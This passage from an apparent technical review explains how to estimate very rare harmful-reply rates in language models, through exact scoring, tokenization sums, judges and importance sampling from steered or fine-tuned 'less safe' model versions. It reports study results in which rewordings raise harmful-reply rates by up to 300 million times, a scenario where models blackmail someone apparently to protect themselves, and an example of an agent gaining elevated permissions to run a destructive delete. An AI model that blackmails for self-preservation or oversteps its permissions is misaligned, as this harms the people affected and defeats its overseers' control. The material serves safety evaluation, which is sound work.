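| Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |

If p is the probability from the scoring engine, r the probability from the engine that wrote the text, and ε the difference in log-odds, then

p / r = p + (1 − p) e^ε

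The drift hardly matters when p is close to 1, because the ratio is also close to 1, but it passes fully into the result when p is close to 0, where the ratio is almost e^ε. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of ε was similar for high- and low-confidence tokens.

*Beyond Reproducibility* reports that probabilities near 0 barely vary between runs, which is true of absolute differences but not necessarily of relative ones. A change from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ would not be visible on its charts, but it raises the probability of the whole dose reply by 10%. The softmax does not reduce the relative variation of the improbable tokens that matter most to an investigator. The same experiments, which ran each prompt 50 times in batches with different other prompts, found larger variations with larger batches and similar variations across four types of processor.

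For the simplified dose reply, the standard deviations in the table imply a typical error of a factor of about 1.2 on the dense model and 1.8 on the mixture-of-experts model, if the drifts at different tokens are independent. If the drifts were all in the same direction, the factors would be about 4 and 60. Even a factor of 60 is too small to turn one in a trillion into one in a million. With mixture-of-experts models, large shifts at single tokens are the bigger worry. About 6% of 60-token replies would contain a token whose log-odds shifted by more than 2, and if that token were the dangerous number, the computed probability would change more than sevenfold.

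Pape and colleagues found much smaller differences, with typical errors in log-probability below 0.01 for most engines. But they measured the model's top choice at each position, which often has a probability close to 1, where the differences shrink. They also processed one request at a time and used a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. Their figure is a reasonable guide for the ordinary words in a reply but is probably too low for the rare ones.

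### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models drift further because a router sends each token through only the few experts it scores highest. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token through a different part of the network. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one engine and rescored the answers in another. About 10% of the routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer.

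They recorded which experts the model used while writing and forced the same choices during scoring. This halved the average divergence between the engines, from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ of a dense model. It also made large disagreements ten times rarer. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller gain on the same model, a 38% reduction in the log-probability mismatch. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replaying the routes as removing the mismatch caused by routing but leaving ordinary numerical differences. Replay requires the routes recorded when the model wrote the reply, so an investigator can use it later only if the service kept that record.

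### What "exact" can mean

Exact scoring is called exact because it has no sampling error. It gives the probability of one token sequence under one set of weights, context, settings, software and hardware. The result can be repeatable to the last digit if the routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *DiFR* (2025), a second party can then rerun the model on the same kind of device and check for an identical result, but only statistical agreement is realistic across different hardware or software. Higher-precision arithmetic reduces the differences between results, although *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cautions that it does not guarantee identical ones.

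None of this recovers the exact probability the service used when it sampled the harmful reply, because that depended on what else was in the batch. A report should therefore give a range, such as a log-probability between −27.2 and −28.1 across three engines and several batch sizes, or a probability of about 10⁻¹². Writing 1.03 × 10⁻¹² would overstate the method's precision. The report should also list the details that Pape and colleagues recommend recording, including the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings and the handling of the prompt template.

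The best evidence is a log of the token probabilities that the service computed as it generated the reply. These probabilities come from the original computation, with its original batch, and can also be used to test the reconstruction. If the logged and recomputed probabilities agree to within ordinary drift over all 60 tokens, the investigator very probably has the right weights, context and settings. If they disagree from the first token, the most likely cause is an error in the prompt.

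## From one wording to every output that counts as the failure

The probability of the recorded reply is a lower bound on the failure rate for its prompt. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of every output in the failure event F, and since no probability is negative, leaving outputs out can only make the sum smaller:

P(F | x) = Σ p(y | x) over all y in F ≥ p(y\* | x)

Here y\* is the recorded reply. An investigator can raise the lower bound by adding the probabilities of other harmful outputs, and it will never exceed the true rate as long as the outputs are all different and all belong to the event. In the dose case, the bound from the recorded reply alone is two million times too low.

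An upper bound is much harder to get. In principle, the investigator could add up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtract the total from 1. But to show that the dose failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, those replies would have to cover more than 99.999% of the probability, and the most likely one has a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer splits a text into tokens in one default way, but the model can produce the same text through other splits. In an example from Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues' *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), a model whose vocabulary contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab can write "cab" as one token, as ca + b, as c + ab or as c + a + b. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*,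 count more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their own abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They also prove that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

Researchers therefore estimate the sum by sampling splits and reweighting them. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this for one type of tokenizer, and Chirkova and colleagues extended it to any type. Chirkova's group found that including the extra splits usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by at most 2%, on GPT-2 and a small BLOOM model. If the same percentages applied to the dose reply's −27.6 nats, its probability would rise by a factor of 1.15 or 1.7, which is very small compared with two million.

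The default split of a rare word into tokens can have little of the word's probability. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the default split had 0.04% of the probability and another had 99.48%, so scoring only the default would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500. Names of medicines are often long and rare too. An investigator who has the text of a reply but not the logged token numbers should score several splits of each unusual word.

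### Nearly the same words

Some of the missing outputs differ from the recorded reply only in a capital letter or an extra space. In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) compute the total probability of all the strings that a simple rewriting rule turns into the same text. If the rule converts everything to lower case, a string begins with "ab" after rewriting if it originally began with "ab", "aB", "Ab" or "AB". Adding the probabilities of those four beginnings therefore covers every such string, whatever follows. The number of possible beginnings doubles with each letter, so the program drops improbable ones as it goes.

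The result is again a lower bound, because the program drops an unknown amount of probability. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a random selection of candidates and divides each one's weight by its chance of selection. The resulting estimate is correct on average, so its distance from the lower bound shows roughly how much probability is missing. The new program can also be much faster. On DNA sequences, it reached position 200 in about five seconds, while the older one ran past a five-minute limit at position 13.

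Rewriting rules don't cover a missing word or a changed spelling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on memorized books to every continuation within a few edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion 50-token sequences lie within two replacements of any given one, so Cooper and colleagues look only for the probable ones. Their beam search keeps 20 partial continuations at a time and tries extending each with every one of the 40 next tokens that top-k sampling allows. After the last step, it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The program discards those that are too far from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This takes about as much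 compute as generating 20 samples.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact text and at least 0.716 of producing something within five edits of it. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book fell below the 0.1% threshold on exact text but rose above it when near matches were included, and 1,289 of these had an exact probability of zero. In one case, text that differed only by a space after a dash had a probability of 0.777. An investigator working from a retyped transcript could therefore compute a probability of zero for a reply the model gives most of the time. The investigator should score near matches before deciding that the settings are wrong.

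The search works well on memorized text because a 50-token continuation can have a probability above 0.1% only if it follows the model's top choices at almost every step. The dose reply contains a number with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the search would drop it. Edit distance is also a poor guide to harm. Replacing the dangerous number with the safe one takes a single edit and gives a harmless reply that is 500,000 times more probable, so a sum over near matches would come almost entirely from harmless replies.

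The investigator can fix the dangerous number and vary only the other words, but this doesn't help much either. In the simplified dose case, each of the other 59 tokens has one competitor. Suppose these competitors change only the wording, and that choosing one does not affect the probabilities of later tokens.

| Dangerous replies counted | Number | Total probability | Share of the failure rate |
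|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded wording | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00005% |
| The most probable wordings | 800 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004% |
| Up to five tokens changed | 5.5 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6% |
| All wordings | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

It would take more than a trillion wordings to account for half of the failure rate. Real replies vary more than this, since they can also differ in sentence order or length.

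### Asking about tokens instead of replies

All the wordings in the table contain the dangerous number, so it is easier to ask how probable the number is than to list the sentences around it. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for answering such questions. It describes an event by the tokens permitted at each position, or by a set of such descriptions that don't overlap. This covers questions such as when a token will first appear, how often it will appear in the next K tokens, and whether it will appear before some other token. Exact answers are usually infeasible to compute because the number of sequences whose probabilities must be summed grows exponentially with K.

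In the dose case, the useful question is whether the first dose in the reply is a dangerous one. To estimate its probability, the program generates openings in which no dose appears. At each position it removes every token that would state a dose, rescales the rest and draws from them. It also records two numbers from before the removal: sₖ, the probability of any dose at position k, and dₖ, the probability of a dangerous one. The opening's contribution for a dangerous dose at position K is

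(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_{K−1}) × d_K

The factors before d_K correct for forcing the model to avoid a dose until then. The program adds the contributions for all positions and averages the totals over many openings.

Suppose that in one opening a dose could appear at only two positions. At the first, the model has a 60% probability of stating a dose and a 10⁻⁶ probability of stating a dangerous one. The other 40% of the time it reaches the second position, where it states a dose with probability 1 and a dangerous one with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The opening's total is 10⁻⁶ + 0.4 × 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The program reads the dangerous number's probability directly, so no sample has to contain that number. If the totals for different openings have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, 100 openings give a relative error of 10%. Counting dangerous replies takes 50 million runs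 to reach the same precision.

Boyd and colleagues compared this kind of sampling with beam search on GPT-2, estimating the probability that a given token would first appear exactly four tokens ahead. With about 1,000 runs of the network per question, the median error was 82% for beam search and 13% for sampling. Beam search did worst where the model spread its probability over many continuations. On four datasets with much smaller vocabularies, the best method was a hybrid that added up the most likely sequences and sampled the rest. Four tokens is a short distance, and the advantage over plain sampling shrank at longer distances. The dose question should be easier than these results suggest, because most of the difficulty in plain sampling comes from the rare number itself.

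Choosing the tokens is harder. A tokenizer may split 4000 into "400" and "0", and a program that stopped after the first token would record a safe dose of 400 mg. Checking for numbers on the list misses "Take eight tablets at once", which may be just as dangerous, and counts "Never take 4,000 mg at once" as a failure, although it is good advice. Counting replies like the last one also breaks the lower bound, because the sum then includes outputs that aren't failures.

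The investigator can restore the bound by having the judge read a sample of the replies. To produce each one, the program picks an opening and a position in proportion to their contributions, inserts one of the listed dangerous numbers according to the model's probabilities, and lets the model finish. Suppose the token event has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the judge marks 400 of 500 finished replies as dangerous. The rate of dangerous replies that state a listed number is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the full failure rate is at least that high, apart from sampling error. If the company had claimed a failure rate below one in ten million, this result would be enough to contradict it. At ten seconds a reply, a pharmacist could read all 500 in under an hour and a half.

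### Different reasoning, same answer

Many assistants now write hidden reasoning, also called a trace, before they answer. The user sees only the answer, and as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out, many different traces may lead to the same one. A model writes a trace z and then an answer y with probability p(z | x) × p(y | x, z). Adding this up over every possible trace gives the probability of the answer:

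p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z) over all z

Scoring the answer straight after the prompt, with reasoning turned off, gives a different quantity from the answer's probability with reasoning on. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) both use separate symbols for the two. The joint probability of the recorded trace and answer can't replace the probability with reasoning on either, because it counts only one of the traces that lead to the answer.

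The sum weights each p(y | x, z) by how often the model writes z, so it is the average of p(y | x, z) over the traces the model would write. An investigator can estimate it by generating N traces, attaching the recorded answer to each one, and scoring the answer exactly:

estimate = (1/N) × [p(y | x, z₁) + … + p(y | x, z_N)]

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this quantity to train models. Instead of letting the model write an answer and checking it, they reward each trace with the probability it gives to the correct answer. They prove that this never increases the variance of their training signal, and the same argument applies to the probability itself. If p is the average and p_z is the probability after trace z, the variance of a single yes-or-no run splits into two parts:

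p(1 − p) = Var(p_z) + average of p_z(1 − p_z)

The first part comes from sampling the trace, and the second from sampling the answer after that trace. Exact scoring removes the second part.

Two practical details from Zhou and colleagues also apply here. The last character of the trace can merge with the first character of the answer into one token, so the trace and answer have to be split where the tokenizer never merges. An answer such as 8/5 can also appear as 1.6, so scoring only one form gives a lower bound on the answer's probability. In the dose case, it would be better to estimate the probability of any dangerous dose after each trace.

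### When one trace supplies the estimate

Suppose an investigator generates 1,000 traces. After 999 of them the harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and after one it has a probability of 10⁻³. The estimate is

(999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³) / 1,000 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

One trace accounts for 99.9% of the estimate. The relative standard error is about 100%, so the investigator has learned little more than the rough size of the probability.

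A second batch of 1,000 traces might give a very different estimate. If one trace in 1,000 is of the dangerous kind, there is a 37% chance that the second batch contains none. The estimate would then be 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low, but it would look precise because all 1,000 values would agree. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100 dangerous traces, and so about 100,000 traces in all, which is a thousandth of the 100 million runs that counting would need.

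Even a large batch can miss a still rarer kind of trace that makes the answer almost certain. If none of 1,000 traces is of that kind, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that such traces make up less than 0.3% of the total. So the data are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, however small the computed probabilities are. Exact scoring makes the estimate more precise for the kinds of reasoning in the sample, but it can't rule out other kinds.

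The dominant trace is worth reading first because it probably contains the step that leads to the harm. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) locate such steps by cutting a trace after each sentence and having the model rewrite the rest. They studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail, regenerated the rest 100 times from each sentence, and had another model judge the results. Sentences in which the model made a plan had a large effect on whether it went on to blackmail, while statements about its own survival had almost none.

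An investigator with the weights can do the same for much rarer answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the curve to plot as the probability of each final answer given the first k tokens of the trace, summed over every way the reasoning could continue. A hundred judged reruns can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁴, because both will almost always give zero failures. Computing the answer's exact probability after each rerun's reasoning can reveal the sentence at which the answer became much more likely, unless most of its probability comes from a few rare continuations that the reruns are likely to miss.

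### Where lists give way to a judge

All of these calculations require a description of the failure that a program can apply to tokens. For the dose, a list of numbers may cover most of the failures. The investigator can test this on failures found without the list, such as those a pharmacist identified while reviewing complaints. If only 25 of 40 such dangerous replies contained a listed number, the list probably misses more than a third of the failures, and the investigator can extend it.

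Extending the list doesn't help when the failure depends on the meaning of the whole reply. For example, an assistant might talk a patient out of treatment by exaggerating side effects, even though each sentence in its reply could also appear in a sensible one. Some researchers, including Jones and colleagues, use a fixed string as a stand-in for harm, but the string's probability may have little to do with how often the model behaves harmfully. Angell and colleagues instead let a judge decide which outputs count as the failure.

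Most judges can only assess finished replies, so the program can't read the probability of failure from a particular token in advance. The investigator has to generate replies and submit them to the judge. In a case as rare as the dose, only one in 500,000 replies from the target model under its normal settings will be a failure. To get enough failures, the investigator has to draw replies from a source where failures are more common, then correct the estimate for that difference.

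## Importance sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling draws replies from a source called the proposal and weights each failure to correct for how often the proposal produces it compared with the target model. If the proposal produces a particular failure a thousand times as often as the target model does, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950. For language models, the usual proposal is a less safe version of the target model.

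### The estimator

Let p(y) be the probability of reply y under the target model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts the reply as a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(y)h(y) over all replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight, w(y). The right-hand side is the average of w(y)h(y) over replies drawn from the proposal, so the investigator draws N replies and computes

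estimate = (1/N) × [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(y_N)h(y_N)]

Suppose only two replies count as failures. The target model gives reply A with probability 0.0009 and reply B with probability 0.0001, so its failure rate is 0.001. The proposal gives A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, so their weights are 0.003 and 0.001. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 300 copies of A and 100 of B. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.001, the target model's failure rate. The other 600 replies are harmless and add nothing to the sum, but they still count towards N.

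The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can (the support condition). If q(y) is zero for one of these failures, the proposal will never draw it, and the estimate will omit its share of the failure rate. A modified language model meets the condition as long as the investigator samples from it without top-k or top-p. The target model's own decoding settings still apply when computing p(y), so if the service used top-k sampling, some of the proposal's replies will have p(y) = 0 and correctly add nothing to the estimate.

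Both probabilities come from exact scoring. The log of the weight is the sum of the differences in log-probability at each token:

ln w(y) = Σₜ [ln p(yₜ | earlier tokens) − ln q(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

Some statistical software divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. Hesterberg advises against this for small probabilities, because the estimate then also depends on the weights of the harmless replies. In one of his tests, which estimated a 1% probability from 40 draws, normalising the weights made the mean squared error about 60 times larger, which was worse than ordinary sampling.

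### How many samples it takes

The best possible proposal is the target model with every harmless reply removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1:

q\*(y) = p(y) h(y) / μ

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability under the target model. Every failure would then have a weight of exactly μ, the target model's failure probability, so a single reply would give μ with no error. Nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains μ, and drawing from it would mean running the target model and discarding everything except the failures, which takes as long as counting them. A good proposal approximates it by failing often and making every failure more probable by about the same factor.

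Two numbers measure how close a proposal comes to this. One is r, the fraction of its replies that fail. The other is c, the coefficient of variation of the weights among the failures, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average weight among failures has to be μ/r for the estimate to come out right, so their average squared weight is (μ/r)²(1 + c²). Only a fraction r of replies contribute. Multiplying by r, subtracting μ² and dividing by μ² gives

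relative variance per sample = (1 + c²)/r − 1

In the dose case, suppose that 30% of the proposal's replies give a dangerous dose and that the weights of those replies have a coefficient of variation of 2. The relative variance per sample is then (1 + 4)/0.3 − 1, or about 15.7. Dividing this by 0.1² gives the number of samples needed for a relative error of 10%, which is about 1,600, compared with 50 million for counting. About 480 of the 1,600 replies would be dangerous, with an average weight of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. Their weights add up to 0.0032, and dividing by 1,600 gives an estimated probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The pharmacist could read the 1,600 replies in four and a half hours, compared with 70 years for the replies needed for counting.

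Yang and colleagues split the same formula into two parts, which they call event scarcity and weight dispersion:

relative variance per sample = (1 − r)/r + c²/r

Here scarcity contributes 2.3 and dispersion 13.3, so most of the error comes from uneven weights. Doubling the share of dangerous replies to 60%, without changing how uneven the weights are, would reduce the number of samples needed to about 730. Halving the coefficient of variation at the original 30% would reduce it to about 570. A cruder modification that made 60% of replies dangerous but tripled the coefficient of variation to 6 would need about 6,100, so a proposal that fails more often can require more samples.

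### When the proposal misses some of the failures

The calculation above assumes that the investigator knows c, but the investigator can only measure how much the weights vary among the failures in the sample. Suppose half of the target model's failures in the dose case state the dose in milligrams and half state it in tablets. The less safe version nearly always uses milligrams. It gives a dangerous number of tablets only once in ten million replies, less often than the target model does.

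A sample of 1,600 replies will almost certainly contain no tablet failures. The milligram failures will have moderately uneven weights, as before, and the estimate will be near 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of about 10%. Its 95% confidence interval, about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, will exclude the true rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the sample will narrow the interval but leave it centered near 10⁻⁶.

The estimator is still unbiased, because about one such sample in 6,000 will contain a tablet failure. That failure will have a weight of about 10, while the milligram failures have an average weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. It will raise the estimate to about 0.006, which is 3,000 times the true rate. Averaged over all possible samples, these rare overestimates exactly make up for the missing half, but an investigator who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an estimate that omits that half.

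Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They warn that the observed weights can't certify that a proposal covers the failures nobody has observed.

Hesterberg suggests a partial safeguard, the defensive mixture. The investigator draws a fixed fraction λ of the replies from the target model and the rest from the less safe version, and computes q(y) for the mixture as a whole. Since q(y) is then at least λp(y), no weight can exceed 1/λ. Importance sampling therefore needs at most about 1/λ times as many samples as counting, however badly the investigator chose the less safe version. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

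This mixture protects the estimate well when failures are common, but it helps very little in the dose example, because a limit of 10 on the weights is still three million times the typical weight. With λ = 0.1, about 160 of the 1,600 replies would come from the target model, which gives a dangerous number of tablets only once in a million replies. Adding a second less safe version that tends to give doses in tablets would make the mixture more useful, but the investigator would first have to suspect that the tablet failures exist.

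### Steering the model towards the failure

Angell and colleagues make their less safe versions by activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it writes. In outline, they average the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples, such as replies that show a behaviour and replies that don't, and use the difference as a direction in the network's internal space. Shifting the activations along that direction makes the behaviour more or less likely, and the size of the shift controls how much. They also mention prompting and further training as ways to make a proposal. Prompting is the simplest to picture, since p and q then come from the same weights with different prompts.

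A strongly steered model fails often but writes unlike the target model, so its weights vary a lot. Two adjustments bring it closer:

- **Mixing** averages the steered model's probabilities with the target model's at every token, in proportions that the investigator chooses.
- **Switching** uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the target model for the rest. Every token after the switch has the same probability under both, so only the opening tokens affect the weight.

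Mixing token by token satisfies the support condition, but it limits the weights much less tightly than a defensive mixture of whole replies does. If half of the probability at each token comes from the target model, the ratio at one token can't exceed 2, but the limit over 60 tokens is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Switching to the target model partway through a reply suits failures that depend on how the reply begins, because a model that has started to comply with a harmful request may well continue without further steering. Switching would work badly for the dose if it happened before the number, because the target model would usually write the safe number.

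The strength of the steering, the mixing proportion and the switching point all have to be chosen. Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, an established technique in rare-event simulation. They first generate a pilot sample, drawing each reply with randomly chosen settings, and weight the failures in it as usual. They then give each candidate setting φ a score:

L(φ) = −(1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) ln q_φ(yᵢ)

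The method selects the candidate proposal with the lowest score. Based on the pilot replies, this candidate is the closest to the ideal proposal, because it gives high probability to the failures that the target model is most likely to produce. Scoring a new candidate takes little compute, since it requires only one pass over each pilot reply and no new sampling. But a kind of failure that is missing from the pilot doesn't affect the score, so the selected proposal may give it too little probability.

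In their main experiment, Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the prompts to choose one proposal for each target model, then applied it to all the prompts. For every model, the chosen proposal had a smaller error than any of the proposals they tested that were steered at fixed strengths.

### How well steering has worked

The main test used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as the repeated-sampling experiment. Angell and colleagues compared estimates from up to 1,000 steered replies per request with the counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most of the estimates agreed closely with the counts. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

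This saving is far smaller than the 30,000-fold saving in the dose calculation, partly because of how Angell and colleagues measured it. They treated the 10,000-run count as the truth, so the comparison couldn't have shown that importance sampling was more accurate than the count. The count is also a poor reference for low failure rates, because a single failure in 10,000 runs leaves the rate very uncertain. Angell and colleagues describe their lowest reference values as less reliable, and they left out requests with no failures in the count. The experiment therefore supports the method for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ but provides little evidence about rarer failures.

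A second test used ordinary questions that might elicit sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. The test used 20 questions for each behavior and two target models, with a larger model as the judge. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. As the variance formula predicts, its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

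Importance sampling needs few enough replies that Angell and colleagues could study the effect of wording on a large scale. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any tricks to get round safety training. Counting harmful replies among 10,000 for each of the resulting 7,725 prompts would have taken 77 million replies per target model, while importance sampling used 500 per prompt. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. On a request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

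The largest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so they checked the worst rewordings by ordinary sampling, with 100 replies to each of 100 requests. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The check confirms that the rewordings are much more dangerous, but it can't confirm the tiny estimates for the original wordings. Under-coverage could also produce an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², so an investigator shouldn't quote such a figure without other evidence.

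In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the steering method independently and got much worse results, though they were proposing a rival method and so had less reason to tune this one. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the average estimate over five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The failures were quite common, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Counting failures in a single set of 1,024 ordinary replies would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%, so it would have been more accurate.

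The likely reason is that the proposals were hardly less safe than the target. Only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the sampled replies were failures. In two of the three categories, the target model fails more often than that without any steering.

Their other test shows the opposite problem. The target was a small model that writes children's stories, and the failure was a toxic story, which it produced about once in 80,000 attempts. This time 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic. Yet over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, three times the failure rate itself. Sampling the same number of stories from the target and counting the toxic ones would have given a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The importance weights were so uneven that they more than cancelled the benefit of seeing thousands of failures.

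Importance sampling does have an advantage over counting. It returned zero in 11% of runs, while a count of that size would have found no failures in about 84%. Even a rough estimate may be much more useful than none to an investigator who needs to know whether the failure is a one-in-100,000 event or a one-in-a-billion event.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of failure after sampling. They built a proposal for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples to estimate the rate at lower thresholds, which include milder stories. The steering method's estimate was 3% off for the original definition, then 20%, 36% and 58% off as the threshold fell. At the lowest threshold it gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, against a reference rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The error grew because the proposal was fitted to very toxic stories and gave too little probability to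 the milder ones. If the pharmacist in the dose case decides halfway through that a somewhat lower dose is also dangerous, the investigator should choose a new proposal and sample again.

### Mistakes by the judge

Angell and colleagues list errors by model judges among the limitations of their method. A single false alarm can distort an importance-sampling estimate more than it would a count. The harmless replies in the dose case have an average weight of about 1.4, because the target model writes them often. If the judge wrongly marks one with a weight of 1 as dangerous in a sample of 1,600, the estimate rises by 1/1,600, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the true failure rate.

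On average, false alarms inflate the estimate by the same amount as in a simple count of flagged replies, but with importance sampling the whole error can come from one heavily weighted reply. This makes the error easy to catch, because a person can read the few dozen flagged replies with the largest weights in minutes.

### Changing the weights by training

Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment, a method for much rarer failures. They train a small set of changes to the model's weights instead of shifting the activations in one direction. This makes it easier for the proposal to change its behaviour in different ways after different openings.

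Yang and colleagues train the less safe model to raise a surrogate, a score that they can compute for any reply and that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failing. Training on the failure itself wouldn't work, because if the model fails once in a hundred million replies, almost every training batch contains no failures and gives no information about how to cause one. The surrogate has to be differentiable so that the training software can compute which changes to the weights would raise it. When the failure is the appearance of a particular word, the surrogate is that word's log-probability averaged over positions, which has a value whether or not the word appears.

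The surrogate can be imperfect because it only guides the search, while the judge's definition of failure determines what counts in the estimate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards only the delete command would also favour harmless attempts by agents without permission, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the result. A surrogate that left out some of the ways to delete the data would be more dangerous, because it would lead to under-coverage.

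Training on the surrogate alone would soon produce a model that writes the target word over and over, in ways the target model never would. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the target, so the training maximises the average of

S(y) − λ R(y)

over replies drawn from the current proposal. S is the surrogate. R adds up, over the tokens of the reply, how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the target model's, and λ sets how strongly that counts. (This λ has nothing to do with the fraction in a defensive mixture.) R is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Yang and colleagues also tried a penalty tied more directly to the variance of the weights, but it worked less well. The largest contributions to that variance come from failures that the proposal almost never writes, so a training batch usually misses them.

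The right value of λ changes during training. If it is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few failures, and if it is too large, failures stay rare. After each batch, the software adjusts λ using the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about as precise an estimate as the unequally weighted ones. It raises λ when the weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are even enough. Once training ends, the investigator freezes the proposal and draws fresh replies for the estimate.

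### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They needed events whose true probabilities they could find another way, so most of the events were the appearance of one given token within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They could compute accurate reference values for these in much the same way as for the first dose in a reply. The smallest reference value was about 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 1.3%.

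The main result is an 800-fold saving in computing time over counting, including training time, for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small. The main accuracy standard was loose, requiring 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. By that standard, estimating the probability of events in 50-token continuations took about 1,100 samples and 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 92 million samples and 25 days for counting. The saving stayed above 800-fold when they tightened the standard to a factor of about three, but they did not test anything close to the 10% error in the dose calculation.

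The gains were much smaller when the event required three words within ten tokens. The table gives some of these results for GPT-2 Small, again for accuracy within a factor of ten. A saving below 1 means counting was faster.

| Words required | Probability | Samples by counting | Samples after training | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
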